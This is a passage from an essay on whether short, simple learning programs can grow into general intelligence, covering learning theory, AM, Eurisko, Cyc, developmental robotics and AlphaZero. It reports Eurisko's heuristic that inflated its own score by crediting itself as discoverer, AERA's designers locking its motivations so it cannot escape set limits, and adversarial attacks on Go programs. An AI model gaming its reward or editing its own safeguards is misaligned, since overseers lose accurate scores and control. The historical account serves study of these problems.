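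This argument also applies to a learner that starts short and grows, even though after a million bits it could contain far more than its original program. *p* is the entire rule that leads from the bits so far to the next guess, including any rewriting the learner does to itself, so the program in step 3 runs the learner with all its growth. Random choices don't help either, because the program can always write whichever bit the learner is less likely to guess. The learner then does about as well as someone tossing a coin.

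Information from another source, such as a library, would help the learner. A program that contradicts the learner would then have to include the library too, so the limit applies to the combined description length of learner and library. The theorem therefore implies little about a short learning program that reads trillions of words of human text before it sees the sequence.

Legg shows that a predictor only slightly longer than *n* bits is enough, and that it can use nearly all of that length to store a single number, *h*. This is the number of programs of up to *n* bits that keep writing forever. The predictor runs all the programs of up to *n* bits in parallel until *h* of them have written one bit more than it has received. It discards those whose output doesn't match the bits received, and predicts the next bit written by one of the others. Without *h*, it couldn't determine how long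 to wait for programs that may never write another bit. The length the theorem requires can therefore come almost entirely from one number, rather than from the many interdependent subsystems that Yudkowsky thought a mind must have.

A short program can learn to predict many complex sequences. For example, a random string as long as an encyclopaedia, repeated forever, has an enormous description length, but a short program that looks for repetition will learn it. Legg describes a single short predictor that learns every sequence whose *n*th bit some program can produce in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. After reading *n* bits, it runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and predicts the next bit from the first one whose output matches the bits so far. Only sequences that take longer than the 2ⁿ-step limit to compute can require a long predictor, and Legg considers those practically impossible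 to compute. If the processes that generate our observations are not that hard to compute, the theorem doesn't rule out a short program that learns them. The obstacle is time, because after only 100 bits this predictor could need around 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps.

Producing the sequence that defeats a predictor also requires having a full copy of the predictor and running it at every step. A human or machine opponent might do this, but the weather doesn't. The construction works against every predictor, however complex, so it limits the robustness of systems that started complex as much as those that started simple.

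Legg also proved that once *n* passes a certain size, probably around 1,000 bits, no consistent formal system can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of description length up to *n*. He concludes that designers will have to find very general predictors mainly by experiment, as Turing expected to do with his child machines.

### An ideal learner, and why every learner needs a bias

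A universal learner with a very short definition exists, although no computer can run it. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, treats every possible program as a hypothesis about where the observations come from. A program of length *L* has weight 2⁻ᴸ, so each additional bit halves its weight. The learner discards every program whose output disagrees with the observations so far. To predict the next bit, it adds up the weights of the remaining programs that output 0 and compares the total with that of the programs that output 1. Suppose the learner has seen 0101 and only two programs remain. One is 10 bits long and alternates forever, while the other is 20 bits long and outputs only 1s from here on. The learner then gives odds of 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, that the next bit is 0.

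This learner makes at most *K* wrong predictions on a sequence produced by a program of *K* bits, however long the sequence continues. The weights of all the programs add up to at most 1 at the start, and the correct program always keeps its weight of 2⁻ᴷ. The learner predicts wrongly only when it gives the correct bit a chance of one half or less, and it then discards at least half of the remaining weight. This can happen at most *K* times, because otherwise the total would fall below the weight of the correct program. If the shortest program for a sequence has 1,000 bits, the learner makes at most 1,000 wrong predictions.

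A computer can't run Solomonoff's learner because some programs go on forever without writing another bit, and no general method can identify them all. Legg's theorem doesn't apply to this learner because a program would have to simulate it to contradict its predictions, and no program can.

Even this learner has an inductive bias, since it prefers short programs. Which programs are short depends on the programming language. A language with a one-word command for printing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would make the encyclopaedia a simple hypothesis. Changing the language changes every description length by no more than a fixed amount, but that amount can greatly affect a learner with little data.

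The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert developed in the 1990s, shows why every learner needs such a preference. If all eight sequences of three bits are equally likely, then whatever bits a predictor has seen so far, the next is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Every predictor therefore gets exactly 12 of the 24 bits right across the eight sequences, whether it searches for patterns or always guesses 0. Predictors also tie in this way on longer sequences, so one learner can beat another on average only if some sequences are more likely than others and its bias favours the likely ones.

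The theorem doesn't show how much bias a learner needs, though people sometimes take it to mean that a general learner must begin with a lot of knowledge about the world. It gives equal weight to every sequence, and almost all sequences have no pattern. At most about one in a thousand has a description even ten bits shorter than itself, because there aren't enough short descriptions. In a world like that, an adult human would do no better than chance. Solomonoff's preference for short programs, which can be stated in one sentence, is enough bias in a world whose regularities some program can express. Built-in knowledge can still save an enormous amount of searching, which matters for any learner that has to run on a real computer.

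### Whether computation can create information

Description length is also the basis for another objection to simple starts. If a program *f* turns data *x* into *f*(*x*), then "run *f* on *x*" is a description of the result, so K(*f*(*x*)) ≤ K(*x*) + K(*f*) + *c*. Computation therefore adds almost no information beyond what the program and data already contain. A system that starts with a short program and works only on its own output would seem unable to end up with more information than it started with.

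Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, contrast this conclusion with the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became better than any human. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and the training program is short, but the trained network has tens of millions of parameters. According to the inequality, the network contains hardly more information than the rules and the training program, which are enough to recreate it. Yet it seems absurd to say that AlphaZero learned almost nothing.

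The puzzle arises because description length ignores how long a program takes to run. With unlimited time, a short program could choose the best chess move without any training, by following every possible line of play to its end. But the time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the board. A player with a few seconds per move needs shortcuts, such as knowing which kinds of position tend to win, and these take space to store. AlphaZero used a great deal of computation in training to produce shortcuts that it could then apply quickly.

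Finzi and colleagues define a measure that takes time into account. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to the possible data within a time limit *T*. The cost of a program *P* is its own length, |*P*|, plus the average number of bits that someone who has *P* still needs in order to specify the actual data *X*, which is log₂ 1/*P*(*X*). If *P*\* is the program with the lowest total cost, then:

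- the epiplexity is |*P*\*|, the amount of structure that a learner with this time limit can extract;
- the time-bounded entropy is the average of log₂ 1/*P*\*(*X*), the part that still looks random to that learner.

A million coin tosses have a million bits of entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the best program only has to give both outcomes equal probability. A million alternating 0s and 1s have very little of either.

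With this measure, computation can create information. Cryptographers use short programs that stretch a small random seed into a long string that nobody can distinguish from coin tosses in a reasonable time. Assuming that such programs are secure, Finzi and colleagues prove that a learner with limited time finds far more information in the string than in the seed. But all of the added information is randomness, so the proof does not show that computation can create anything for a learner to learn from.

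For evidence that computation can also create structure, they turned to cellular automata. Theirs consist of a row of 64 cells, each holding 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so eight bits are enough to specify a rule. The researchers trained networks of the kind used for language models to look at a row and predict what it would be 48 steps later. They compared three rules:

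| Rule | Progress in training | Apparent randomness | Structure extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Quickly reached the best possible predictions | Little | Little |
| 30 | None | The maximum | Almost none |
| 54 | Slow, but it continued as computing increased | A moderate amount | Much |

Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After 48 steps the reversals cancel out, and the original row has moved 48 places to the right. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide, so a network can make better predictions by learning how they move. All three rules have the same length and ran for the same number of steps, so a rule's length can't explain how much there is to learn from it.

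Another experiment shows why a learner picks up this structure. The researchers compared networks that predicted the result of 64 steps of rule 54 directly with networks that wrote out some of the rows in between. With little computing, direct prediction worked better, and the extracted structure grew as computing increased. Beyond a certain point, writing out intermediate rows suddenly worked better, and the extracted structure fell sharply. The networks that did this had probably learned the eight-bit rule itself and had enough computing to apply it repeatedly. The networks without enough computing for that used knowledge about the travelling patterns instead. Finzi and colleagues regard the sudden fall in structure as unusual, and expect that with natural data more computing will normally reveal more structure.

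The experiments support the idea better than the proofs do. The proofs show only that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the size of the data, which is very slow. Finzi and colleagues think there is probably no fixed limit to how much larger a learner's best model can be than the program that generated its data, but they haven't proved it. Their measurements are estimates based on how particular networks train, and a shorter model might do as well. Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner extracts, not whether that structure is useful for anything else.

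They did find a case where networks that extracted more structure also had broader ability. They trained networks on the same chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and the other with the position first. According to classical information theory, both formats contain the same amount of information. But working out the position from the moves only requires applying them in order, while predicting the moves from the position requires some grasp of how it could have arisen. The networks that saw the position first extracted more structure. After some further training on new tasks, they did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. How much a system can learn from an environment therefore depends on how the information is presented as well as on how much there is.

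### Which meaning of "simple" each result concerns

Von Neumann's critical size concerns the length of a design, but the required length depends on the environment. The introspection threshold fits none of the four meanings of "simple", because a one-line program can contain a description of itself while an enormous network may have none. Legg's theorem is about short programs and assumes unlimited capacity. Solomonoff induction and the no-free-lunch theorem concern built-in knowledge, and together they show that a learner needs some bias, but that the bias can be very small if computing is unlimited. Epiplexity concerns capacity and environment, because it measures what a learner with limited computing can learn from particular data. None of these results proves that a short program with little built-in knowledge must stall when it has a large capacity and a rich environment, and none guarantees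 that it will make progress in a reasonable time.

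## Early programs meant to grow from a small base

From the 1970s, several researchers built programs meant to keep extending their own abilities. All the programs learned something, but none became generally capable, and their builders and critics disagreed about why.

### AM

Lenat's doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976), describes a program for inventing mathematical concepts. AM started with 115 simple concepts about sets, such as equality and deletion, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. Each concept was a kind of form with about 25 blanks, including a definition, examples and an estimate of the concept's worth. Most of the blanks were empty at the start. Lenat gave AM no concept of a number or a proof.

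AM kept a list of tasks, with reasons for doing each. It took the task with the best reasons and applied the relevant heuristics, which could fill in missing information about a concept, define a new concept or add tasks to the list. For example, AM looked for examples that passed its test for set equality and found very few. One heuristic was to loosen any test that is rarely passed, so AM loosened this one and got a test for whether two collections have the same length.

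*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) explains that a heuristic called CANONIZE then looked for a standard form in which any two collections of the same size would be equal. It replaced every element with the symbol T, so any collection of three things became T, T, T. Lenat saw that these rows of Ts could stand for whole numbers and named the concept "Numbers".

AM went on to find multiplication. Another heuristic was to study the inverse of any interesting operation, and the inverse of multiplication gives a number's divisors. Another was to look at extreme cases, and the numbers with the fewest divisors are the primes. AM also conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes. It then restricted addition to primes and arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, about writing even numbers as sums of primes. AM reached these ideas starting from sets, though it found nothing by itself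 that was new to mathematicians.

AM then made few new discoveries. Its definitions had grown from a couple of lines to half a page, and its ways of combining and changing them now rarely produced anything useful.

### Rival explanations of AM

Lenat thought at first that AM had stalled because it could not invent heuristics for the new subjects it opened up. This seemed easy to fix by treating heuristics as one more subject for AM to explore. When he tried this, the new heuristics were almost always useless or worse. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown therefore gave more weight to how AM represented its concepts.

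AM stored each definition as a short program in Lisp, a programming language with close ties to mathematics. Its test for a "set of sets" checked that a thing was a set and that each of its elements was a set too. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout gave a test for lists of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Small changes to the code often produced meaningful mathematics, so AM could find good concepts without understanding what it was changing. But the conditions and actions of heuristics could each take up more than a page of Lisp, and small changes to that much code usually produced nonsense. Minsky suspected that baby machines in general stalled because of how they represented knowledge, and AM is a well-documented example of how that can happen.

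Haase, who partly rebuilt AM and its successor, found another obstacle. A program can keep making discoveries only if it can build further concepts from its new ones. CANONIZE did not allow this, because it recognised only a few kinds of change to a list, all fixed in advance, and the rows of identical Ts it produced had no structure for it to work on. AM used it only once, for the step to numbers.

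Reusing every new concept causes a different problem, because the number of possible combinations quickly becomes enormous. If AM had combined each of its 115 concepts with every other and with itself, in both orders, it would have had 115² = 13,225 new concepts. Combining those in the same way gives about 175 million, and one more round gives about 3 × 10¹⁶. A program therefore has to choose which concepts to pursue, and it has to keep choosing well as the concepts become less familiar.

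In *Lenat's AM program*, a post to an AI mailing list, Dietterich (1987) objected that Lenat and his co-authors had given three different explanations in about ten years and had not rigorously tested any of them. He guessed that AM's operations for creating concepts happened to produce many interesting ones, so neither the heuristics nor Lisp mattered much. He had some evidence from Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, who had devised a set of operations and applied them by brute force. They produced addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and other concepts without changing the code of the concepts they started from. This makes it doubtful that AM needed its heuristics to get as far as it did. But Shen had to choose the operations, and a good choice may contain much of the same knowledge as the heuristics.

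It was also hard to establish what AM had done. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained that the techniques behind its impressive performance were obscure, which made it a poor foundation for further research. They warned that a researcher's written theory may not match the program that supposedly confirms it. For example, accounts of how AM found the primes differ. Lenat's overview credits the heuristic about extreme cases, while Haase credits one that defines a new concept where two existing concepts overlap. Lenat conceded that his description was sloppy in places, but maintained that AM chose its tasks in the way he had reported.

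### Eurisko

Lenat built Eurisko to discover heuristics as well as concepts. *EURISKO* (1983) describes how he got around the problem with Lisp by dividing each heuristic among dozens of small slots, such as separate ones for different kinds of condition and action. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and small changes began to produce useful heuristics again. Eurisko could also define new kinds of slot when the old ones became overloaded.

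Eurisko learned some rules about making rules. In one case, it changed "and" to "or" in the conditions of a successful heuristic. The new conditions marked the heuristic as relevant much more often, but it never turned out to be relevant in more cases. Eurisko deleted the new version and wrote several rules that would each have prevented the mistake. It tested these and kept a rule against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

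Eurisko's most famous success was in Traveller, a game in which players design fleets of spaceships and fight with them. Lenat added 146 concepts to describe the game and supplied a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko simulated battles between variations of this fleet and derived design rules from the differences between winners and losers. By the 1981 tournament it had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most of its opponents entered about twenty large ships. Eurisko won, and after the organisers changed the rules, it won again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

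Many of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes in the game's rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit then left 100, which was still enough. Every morning, Lenat removed any of Eurisko's rules that looked wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the victory and Eurisko 40%, and thought neither could have won alone. This was at most partial bootstrapping, since a designer repaired the system throughout.

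The program did less well in mathematics. It started with about 200 concepts and examined another thousand in about 500 hours. It rated 200 of these as interesting, including 11 valuable new heuristics, but none of the heuristics was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that mathematicians had already explored these fields thoroughly, or that he had organised the concepts too rigidly.

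Eurisko's power to change itself also caused trouble. One new heuristic quickly earned almost the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture. Lenat found such tricks hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually put a small part of the code out of their reach. He had also hoped that Eurisko would improve the code that controlled its own work, but its attempts always led to bugs.

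### Cyc

By 1987 Lenat had another explanation for why AM and Eurisko had stalled. He had expected computer time to be the final limit, but he and Edward Feigenbaum concluded, in a passage that Dietterich quotes, that the limit was "the need to have a massive fraction of consensus reality already in the machine". In *When Will Machines Learn?* (1989), Lenat asks why learning programs don't keep going until they become generally intelligent. He answers that people mostly learn "at the fringe of what we already know", often by analogy. The more they know, the more they can learn and the faster, so a program that knows very little has little basis for learning more.

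A program without everyday knowledge can't read well enough to get that knowledge from books. For example, Lenat (1995) points out that Japanese has no single word for liquid water, so a program translating a sentence about somebody pouring water into a teacup has to work out that the water is hot. This is trivial for anyone who knows about tea. Lenat thought the only solution was to "prime the pump" by writing a million facts and rules by hand, which he had started doing in 1984 in a project called Cyc. His plan was the reverse of Turing's, because people would build in an enormous amount of knowledge before the program did most of its learning.

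Lenat and Feigenbaum also argued for storing specific knowledge instead of relying on general methods to find it. Searching for a solution can take much more work than remembering one. For example, most people know about electricity, but few learned about it by flying a kite in a thunderstorm. A learner with only general methods would have too many possibilities to search.

*Cyc*, Liu's essay on the project's history, reports that after forty years Cyc had 30 million rules, far more than the original million, and had taken 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years of work. That is two-thirds of the 3,000 person-years of programming that Turing's child machine was meant to avoid. Liu found no evidence that Cyc was generally intelligent, though the company's secrecy makes the system hard to assess.

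The system did find practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how a new company, Lucid, was using it to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for medical studies. The system could explain each choice, but people had to add new information to it for the job, so it evidently still couldn't acquire all the knowledge it needed on its own.

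Cyc is evidence that a large amount of built-in knowledge isn't enough for a system to take off. It doesn't refute Lenat's claim about the fringe, because his team may have written down too little knowledge or the wrong kind. It could be the wrong kind because, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued, engineers' concepts may not suit a machine with different senses, and people may be wrong about which concepts they themselves use. In the obituary *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus doesn't expect anyone to adopt Cyc as it stands, but argues that machines still need what Lenat was trying to give them. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) propose building something similar in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*.

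### Drescher's simulated infant

Other researchers hoped that a machine could acquire common sense by itself, as a baby does. Gary Drescher's doctoral work, published in 1991, was an early and influential attempt. Drescher based his program on the theory of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. Piaget thought that infants start with a few reflexes, such as sucking, and build all later behaviour by repeating, varying and combining what they can already do. *Learning like a baby* (Guerin, 2011) surveys Drescher's project and those that followed it.

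Drescher's simulated baby had a hand, an eye and a mouth, and lived in a world of 7 × 7 squares with a few objects. Its unit of knowledge was the schema, a prediction with three parts: in a certain context, a certain action will have a certain result. The program built schemas in steps:

1. A schema starts as an action alone, such as moving the hand backwards.
2. The program repeats the action and records what tends to follow. Sometimes the hand ends up touching the mouth, so the program makes a schema with that result.
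3. It then looks for conditions that make the result more reliable. The hand reaches the mouth if it was in front of the mouth to begin with, so this becomes the context.

After exploring for a while, the program could reliably predict the effects of most of its actions. But the objects sometimes moved by themselves, so reaching for the same place didn't always work. To deal with this, the program created what Drescher called a synthetic item, a signal that switched on when a grab had recently succeeded and off when one failed. The signal was usually on when the object was there, even if the baby could not see or feel it. The program had started to represent objects as existing when nobody perceived them, though only in the sense that a grab would probably succeed.

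The program got no further, partly because there was little more to learn in its world. It was also extremely inefficient. It added one condition or result at a time, kept every intermediate schema, and updated the statistics for all of them at every step, so in a larger world it would soon have had too many schemas to handle.

Later researchers fixed much of the inefficiency. Harold Chaput's program (2004) learned everything that Drescher's had, but with a fixed amount of storage for which possible schemas competed. Michael Holmes and Charles Isbell generalised the idea of the synthetic item. They proved that, in any finite world without chance events, a learner can make perfect predictions from a finite summary of its past observations, even if it cannot see everything. So Drescher's basic method was sounder than his program's performance suggested. Guerin also describes several projects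 that put similar ideas into other worlds:

| Project | World | Main idea | What it learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaput's robot | Objects to find and pick up | Master one level of schemas, freeze it, then build the next | To turn twice before approaching an object that was slightly off-centre |
| Petitagé, by Georgi Stojanov and colleagues | Simulated walls and food | Drives such as hunger give some schemas more value | A partial map, and the difference between corridors and open spaces |
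| Jean, by Paul Cohen and colleagues | A simulated chase after cats and balls | Divide a situation into two when predictions about it are uncertain | That cats are harder to catch than balls, and how near it has to get to a cat |
| A robot dog, by Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues | A play mat with things to bite and hit | Reward actions that improve the robot's own predictions | To look around, then to bite, then to hit |

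The robot dog came closest to choosing its own curriculum. It was rewarded for improving its predictions, so it moved on from an activity once it could predict it well. It also built on earlier skills, learning to look at objects before it learned to aim its bites at the one it could bite. But its designers had given it sensors that reported whether it was seeing or biting an object, and Jean was likewise given its distance from the cat. In Guerin's view, a learner that is given such abstractions cannot go back to the raw data to find a different one when a new problem requires it. He also found it hard to rank the projects because nearly every one used a different world.

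### Developmental robotics and AERA

Programs of this kind belong to developmental AI, which is called developmental robotics when the learner has a body. Stefik and Price (2023), in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, describe two barriers to progress. The Toddler Barrier is roughly the level of a two-year-old child, before speech becomes fluent. The Reading Barrier is the ability to learn from written sources skillfully and skeptically, including judging which to trust. In September 2023, they judged that developmental projects had not fully reached the first barrier and had not crossed the second. They recommend this approach over both hand-built systems and language models, so they had no obvious motive to understate its progress.

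Researchers had already demonstrated some of a toddler's abilities, including perception, handling of objects, curiosity, imitation and some early language learning, but the projects lacked a single system that combined them. Stefik and Price illustrate this with a toddler who sees his father standing at a closet with his arms full of packages and runs over to open the door. The child has to recognise what his father wants, see that the packages will fall if his father frees a hand, and realise that he could help. Babies develop the abilities behind this together, whereas engineers usually work on them one at a time.

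Stefik and Price propose systems that start with a broad set of innate abilities, which designers could write, copy or evolve. The systems would later learn from people. Stefik and Price argue that no individual could learn everything it needs from its own experience. If so, a program alone in a small simulated world can learn only so much, however good its learning procedure is.

AERA, a system from a European project, started smaller and interacted with people. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) calls its starting code a "seed", a minimal set of handwritten instructions. The system builds models of its surroundings and its own operation, uses them to predict events and pursue goals, and discards models that perform badly. By observing conversations, a prototype learned to converse with people in real time, using more than words. This is a much richer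 task than any in Drescher's world.

AERA starts with more than the size of its seed suggests. Its design allows ready-made components for jobs such as speech recognition and machine vision, which Nivel and colleagues treat as part of the environment. They also say that no system can build itself completely from scratch. AERA cannot rewrite the management of its own motivations, because its designers wanted to keep it from escaping the limits they had set. Lenat similarly had to protect part of Eurisko. The prototype's conversation shows that a small seed can grow into a complex skill, but it doesn't show that one can grow into general capability.

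### Why they stalled, and how much computing they had

These histories are part of the record behind the "bootstrap fallacy" that Hall discusses. Several problems recur in these histories, and faster computers would have solved only some of them.

Useful discoveries may be rare. When Eurisko designed electronic circuits, about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting. Lenat said that if the figure had been one in a billion, the task would have been out of reach in the 1980s. Eurisko spent 1,300 hours of computer time on its Traveller fleets, and each battle took between 2 and 30 minutes, so it simulated at most 39,000 battles and perhaps only a few thousand. A much faster computer could have found designs that Eurisko had no chance of finding.

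More computing power helps much less when the number of candidates grows very quickly, as with AM's combined concepts. Even unlimited speed would not have let CANONIZE work on its rows of Ts, or given Drescher's baby anything new to discover once it had learned its 49 squares. Better search can even make a faulty score more harmful, because it makes it easier to find a heuristic that gets undeserved credit.

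The problems also had different remedies. When Lenat gave AM a couple of dozen concepts from plane geometry, it was almost as productive as before, so its heuristics were useful beyond sets and numbers. Using smaller pieces of code made Eurisko's changes useful again, and limiting storage made Drescher's method practical. But each time, a person found and removed the obstacle. The projects are therefore good evidence of what can stop a particular program, but much weaker evidence that a program could never remove such obstacles itself.

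These failures are even weaker evidence about simplicity. AM had hundreds of hand-written concepts and rules, Cyc had millions, and Drescher's simulated baby had almost none, yet all three fell short of general capability. All three also had small capacity by later standards. No project in this section combined little built-in knowledge with large capacity and a rich environment, so their failures can't show whether that combination would stall.

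## Simple learning procedures given a game, a simulated world or the written record

Since the 2010s, researchers have had enough computing power to build learners with large capacity and little built-in knowledge. The most famous examples are programs that start by playing board games at random, practise only against themselves, and become stronger than any human within about a day.

### How AlphaZero learns

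AlphaZero, from the company DeepMind, plays chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Given a position, the network produces a probability *p* for every move and a number *v* between −1 and 1 that estimates how the game will end. The parameters start as random numbers, so at first both outputs are useless. Training then repeats four steps:

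1. The program searches. It follows 800 lines of play from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to promising positions, or that it has rarely tried. At the end of each line, the network's *v* for the new position counts towards the average for the moves that led there.
2. It plays. It picks a move with a probability proportional to how often the search chose it, does the same for the other side, and continues until the game ends. The rules determine the result *z*, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and 1 for a win.
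3. It updates the network, bringing *v* closer to *z* and each *p* closer to π, that move's share of the search. The quantity it reduces is (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*, plus a small penalty on large parameters.
4. It uses the updated network in the next search.

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search finds that the move is strong and devotes 60% of its effort to it. The update then moves the network's probability from 10% towards 60%. In similar positions, the network will suggest such moves immediately, so the search can look further ahead. No designer intervenes between rounds, so this is a real case of bootstrapping.

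A two-player game gives a bootstrapping learner much of what it needs. Even random play produces winners, so the learner can have a first success without any skill. When the learner plays against itself, its opponent improves exactly as fast as it does, which keeps the difficulty suitable. The result is also always scored correctly under the rules. Few tasks outside games have all these advantages.

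| Game | Training | Games against itself | Program it overtook during training | Final match of 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish, after 4 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo, in under 2 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Lee, after 8 hours | 60 wins, 40 losses against AlphaGo Zero |

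Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs that contained a lot of hand-written knowledge, while AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero were DeepMind's earlier Go programs. The training times are short only because 5,000 specialised chips generated games at the same time. One chip would have needed about five years to generate the chess games, and a person playing ten games a day would need 12,000 years.

AlphaZero rediscovered the twelve most popular human chess openings. During play it examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so much of its strength came from having learned which moves deserve attention. This knowledge seems to have no source if one considers only the length of the rules and the program.

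### How blank the slate was

Silver and colleagues described AlphaZero as a blank slate that knew only the rules, but they also listed other things they had built in. The network's inputs and outputs are grids shaped like the board, with extra layers for details such as castling. The program was also given the typical number of legal moves, a maximum game length and a ready-made search procedure.

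*Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018) treats a mind as the product of innate procedures, innate formats for representing the world, innate knowledge, and experience. In a true blank slate, nearly everything would come from experience. Marcus argues that AlphaZero and its predecessors were not blank slates, because they didn't learn to search and their convolutional networks were built to recognise a pattern wherever it appears on the board. An earlier DeepMind program for Atari video games started with much less, namely the pixels, the score and the joystick movements. Marcus suspects that it could not have learned Go, and concludes that the extra structure explains part of the later programs' success.

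Some of the built-in structure mattered little. The rules of Go stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected, and AlphaGo Zero had this fact built in. AlphaZero won 60 of their 100 games without it. Chess also suits a convolutional network less well than Go does, because pawns move in only one direction and a queen can cross the whole board. When Silver and colleagues replaced the grid of possible moves in chess and shogi with a plain list, AlphaZero trained slightly more slowly but reached almost the same strength.

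The rules and the search were harder to remove. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presents MuZero, DeepMind's next program, which does without most of the rules. When looking ahead, AlphaZero used the rules to work out the position after a move, list the legal replies and recognise the end of a game. MuZero uses a learned model for all three. One network turns the program's input into a list of numbers. Another takes those numbers and a possible move, and predicts the next list and any points scored. A third estimates from each list which moves are good and who will win. Training rewards only accurate predictions, so the numbers need not describe a board.

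MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. It also learned 57 Atari games, and on the median game its margin over random play was about 20 times that of human testers. Marcus had expected that a system for both board games and video games would probably need more innate machinery than a program for either alone. MuZero learned both with less built-in knowledge of the rules than AlphaZero had.

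MuZero's starting system still included the rules of the game, but in the environment. The environment provided the legal moves in the actual position, carried out the chosen move and reported the winner. The researchers also decided how much information MuZero received. In chess, for example, they gave it the last 100 positions so that it could predict draws.

The search also stayed, and there is good evidence that it mattered. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a version for the game Ms. Pac-Man using a standard method without search, with the same network size and amount of training. It learned more slowly and reached a much lower final score. Marcus was therefore right that these programs depend heavily on a procedure that people designed. But a search procedure takes little code and contains no facts about any particular game. It is the kind of general method that Sutton wants developers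 to build in, so the need for it is much stronger evidence against a blank slate than against a simple start.

### Weak players that beat superhuman programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a program that beats every human champion can still have weak points that an opponent could exploit. The program was KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play KataGo repeatedly. KataGo did not learn from these games, so the adversary only had to learn to beat one fixed opponent.

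The adversary learned to win 97% of its games against a version of KataGo much stronger than the best human players, using 14% of the computing that had gone into KataGo. Yet human amateurs beat the adversary easily, because it had learned to exploit a particular mistake that KataGo makes rather than to play Go well. The adversary lets KataGo form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring.

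Examining more positions before each move helped KataGo only a little. At ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 36 of 50 games. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from records of the adversary's games. He then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. People have since used the trick against several other leading Go programs.

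Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied three defences:

- **Practice positions.** From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small fraction of its practice games from positions with such rings. This stopped the original adversary. But Tseng and colleagues retrained it, and the new version won 65% of its games against KataGo's network from December 2023. After the developer added more positions, yet another version won 56% against the network from May 2024, although KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. A different adversary found an unrelated weakness, which involved getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.
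- **An arms race.** The researchers alternately trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. The final KataGo could usually beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computing as this KataGo, won 81% of its games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, again by capturing a ring.
- **Another kind of network.** The researchers trained a strong Go program on a vision transformer, which lacks the built-in bias of a convolutional network. Adversaries beat it with the same trick.

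The vision transformer result makes it unlikely that the bias of convolutional networks is to blame. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, since a program that plays only against itself may rarely explore unusual positions. If they are right, the fault lies in the environment, and running the same training for longer may never correct it. KataGo had already trained for the equivalent of 15,000 days on one powerful graphics chip. The improvements came when people noticed a weakness and added suitable positions to the training, so they were repairs by a designer rather than bootstrapping.

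Some vulnerability is unavoidable, since Legg's construction defeats any predictor if the opponent has a full copy of it, and the adversaries could query KataGo's network while they trained. But novices can learn to defend against the ring attack from a short explanation, while KataGo kept losing to variations of it after training on many examples. Other self-play programs have similar gaps. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders, a pattern that beginners learn. Wang and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which might work better but would take more computation.

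### Finding the learning rule by machine

DeepMind's researchers wrote AlphaZero's learning procedure themselves. Other researchers have started with something simpler and had a machine search for the procedure. *AutoML-Zero* (2020) describes an early attempt that evolved programs from empty ones. Each program had three parts, which set up its memory, made predictions and learned from the right answers. Random changes added, removed or altered simple mathematical operations, and the programs that predicted best survived.

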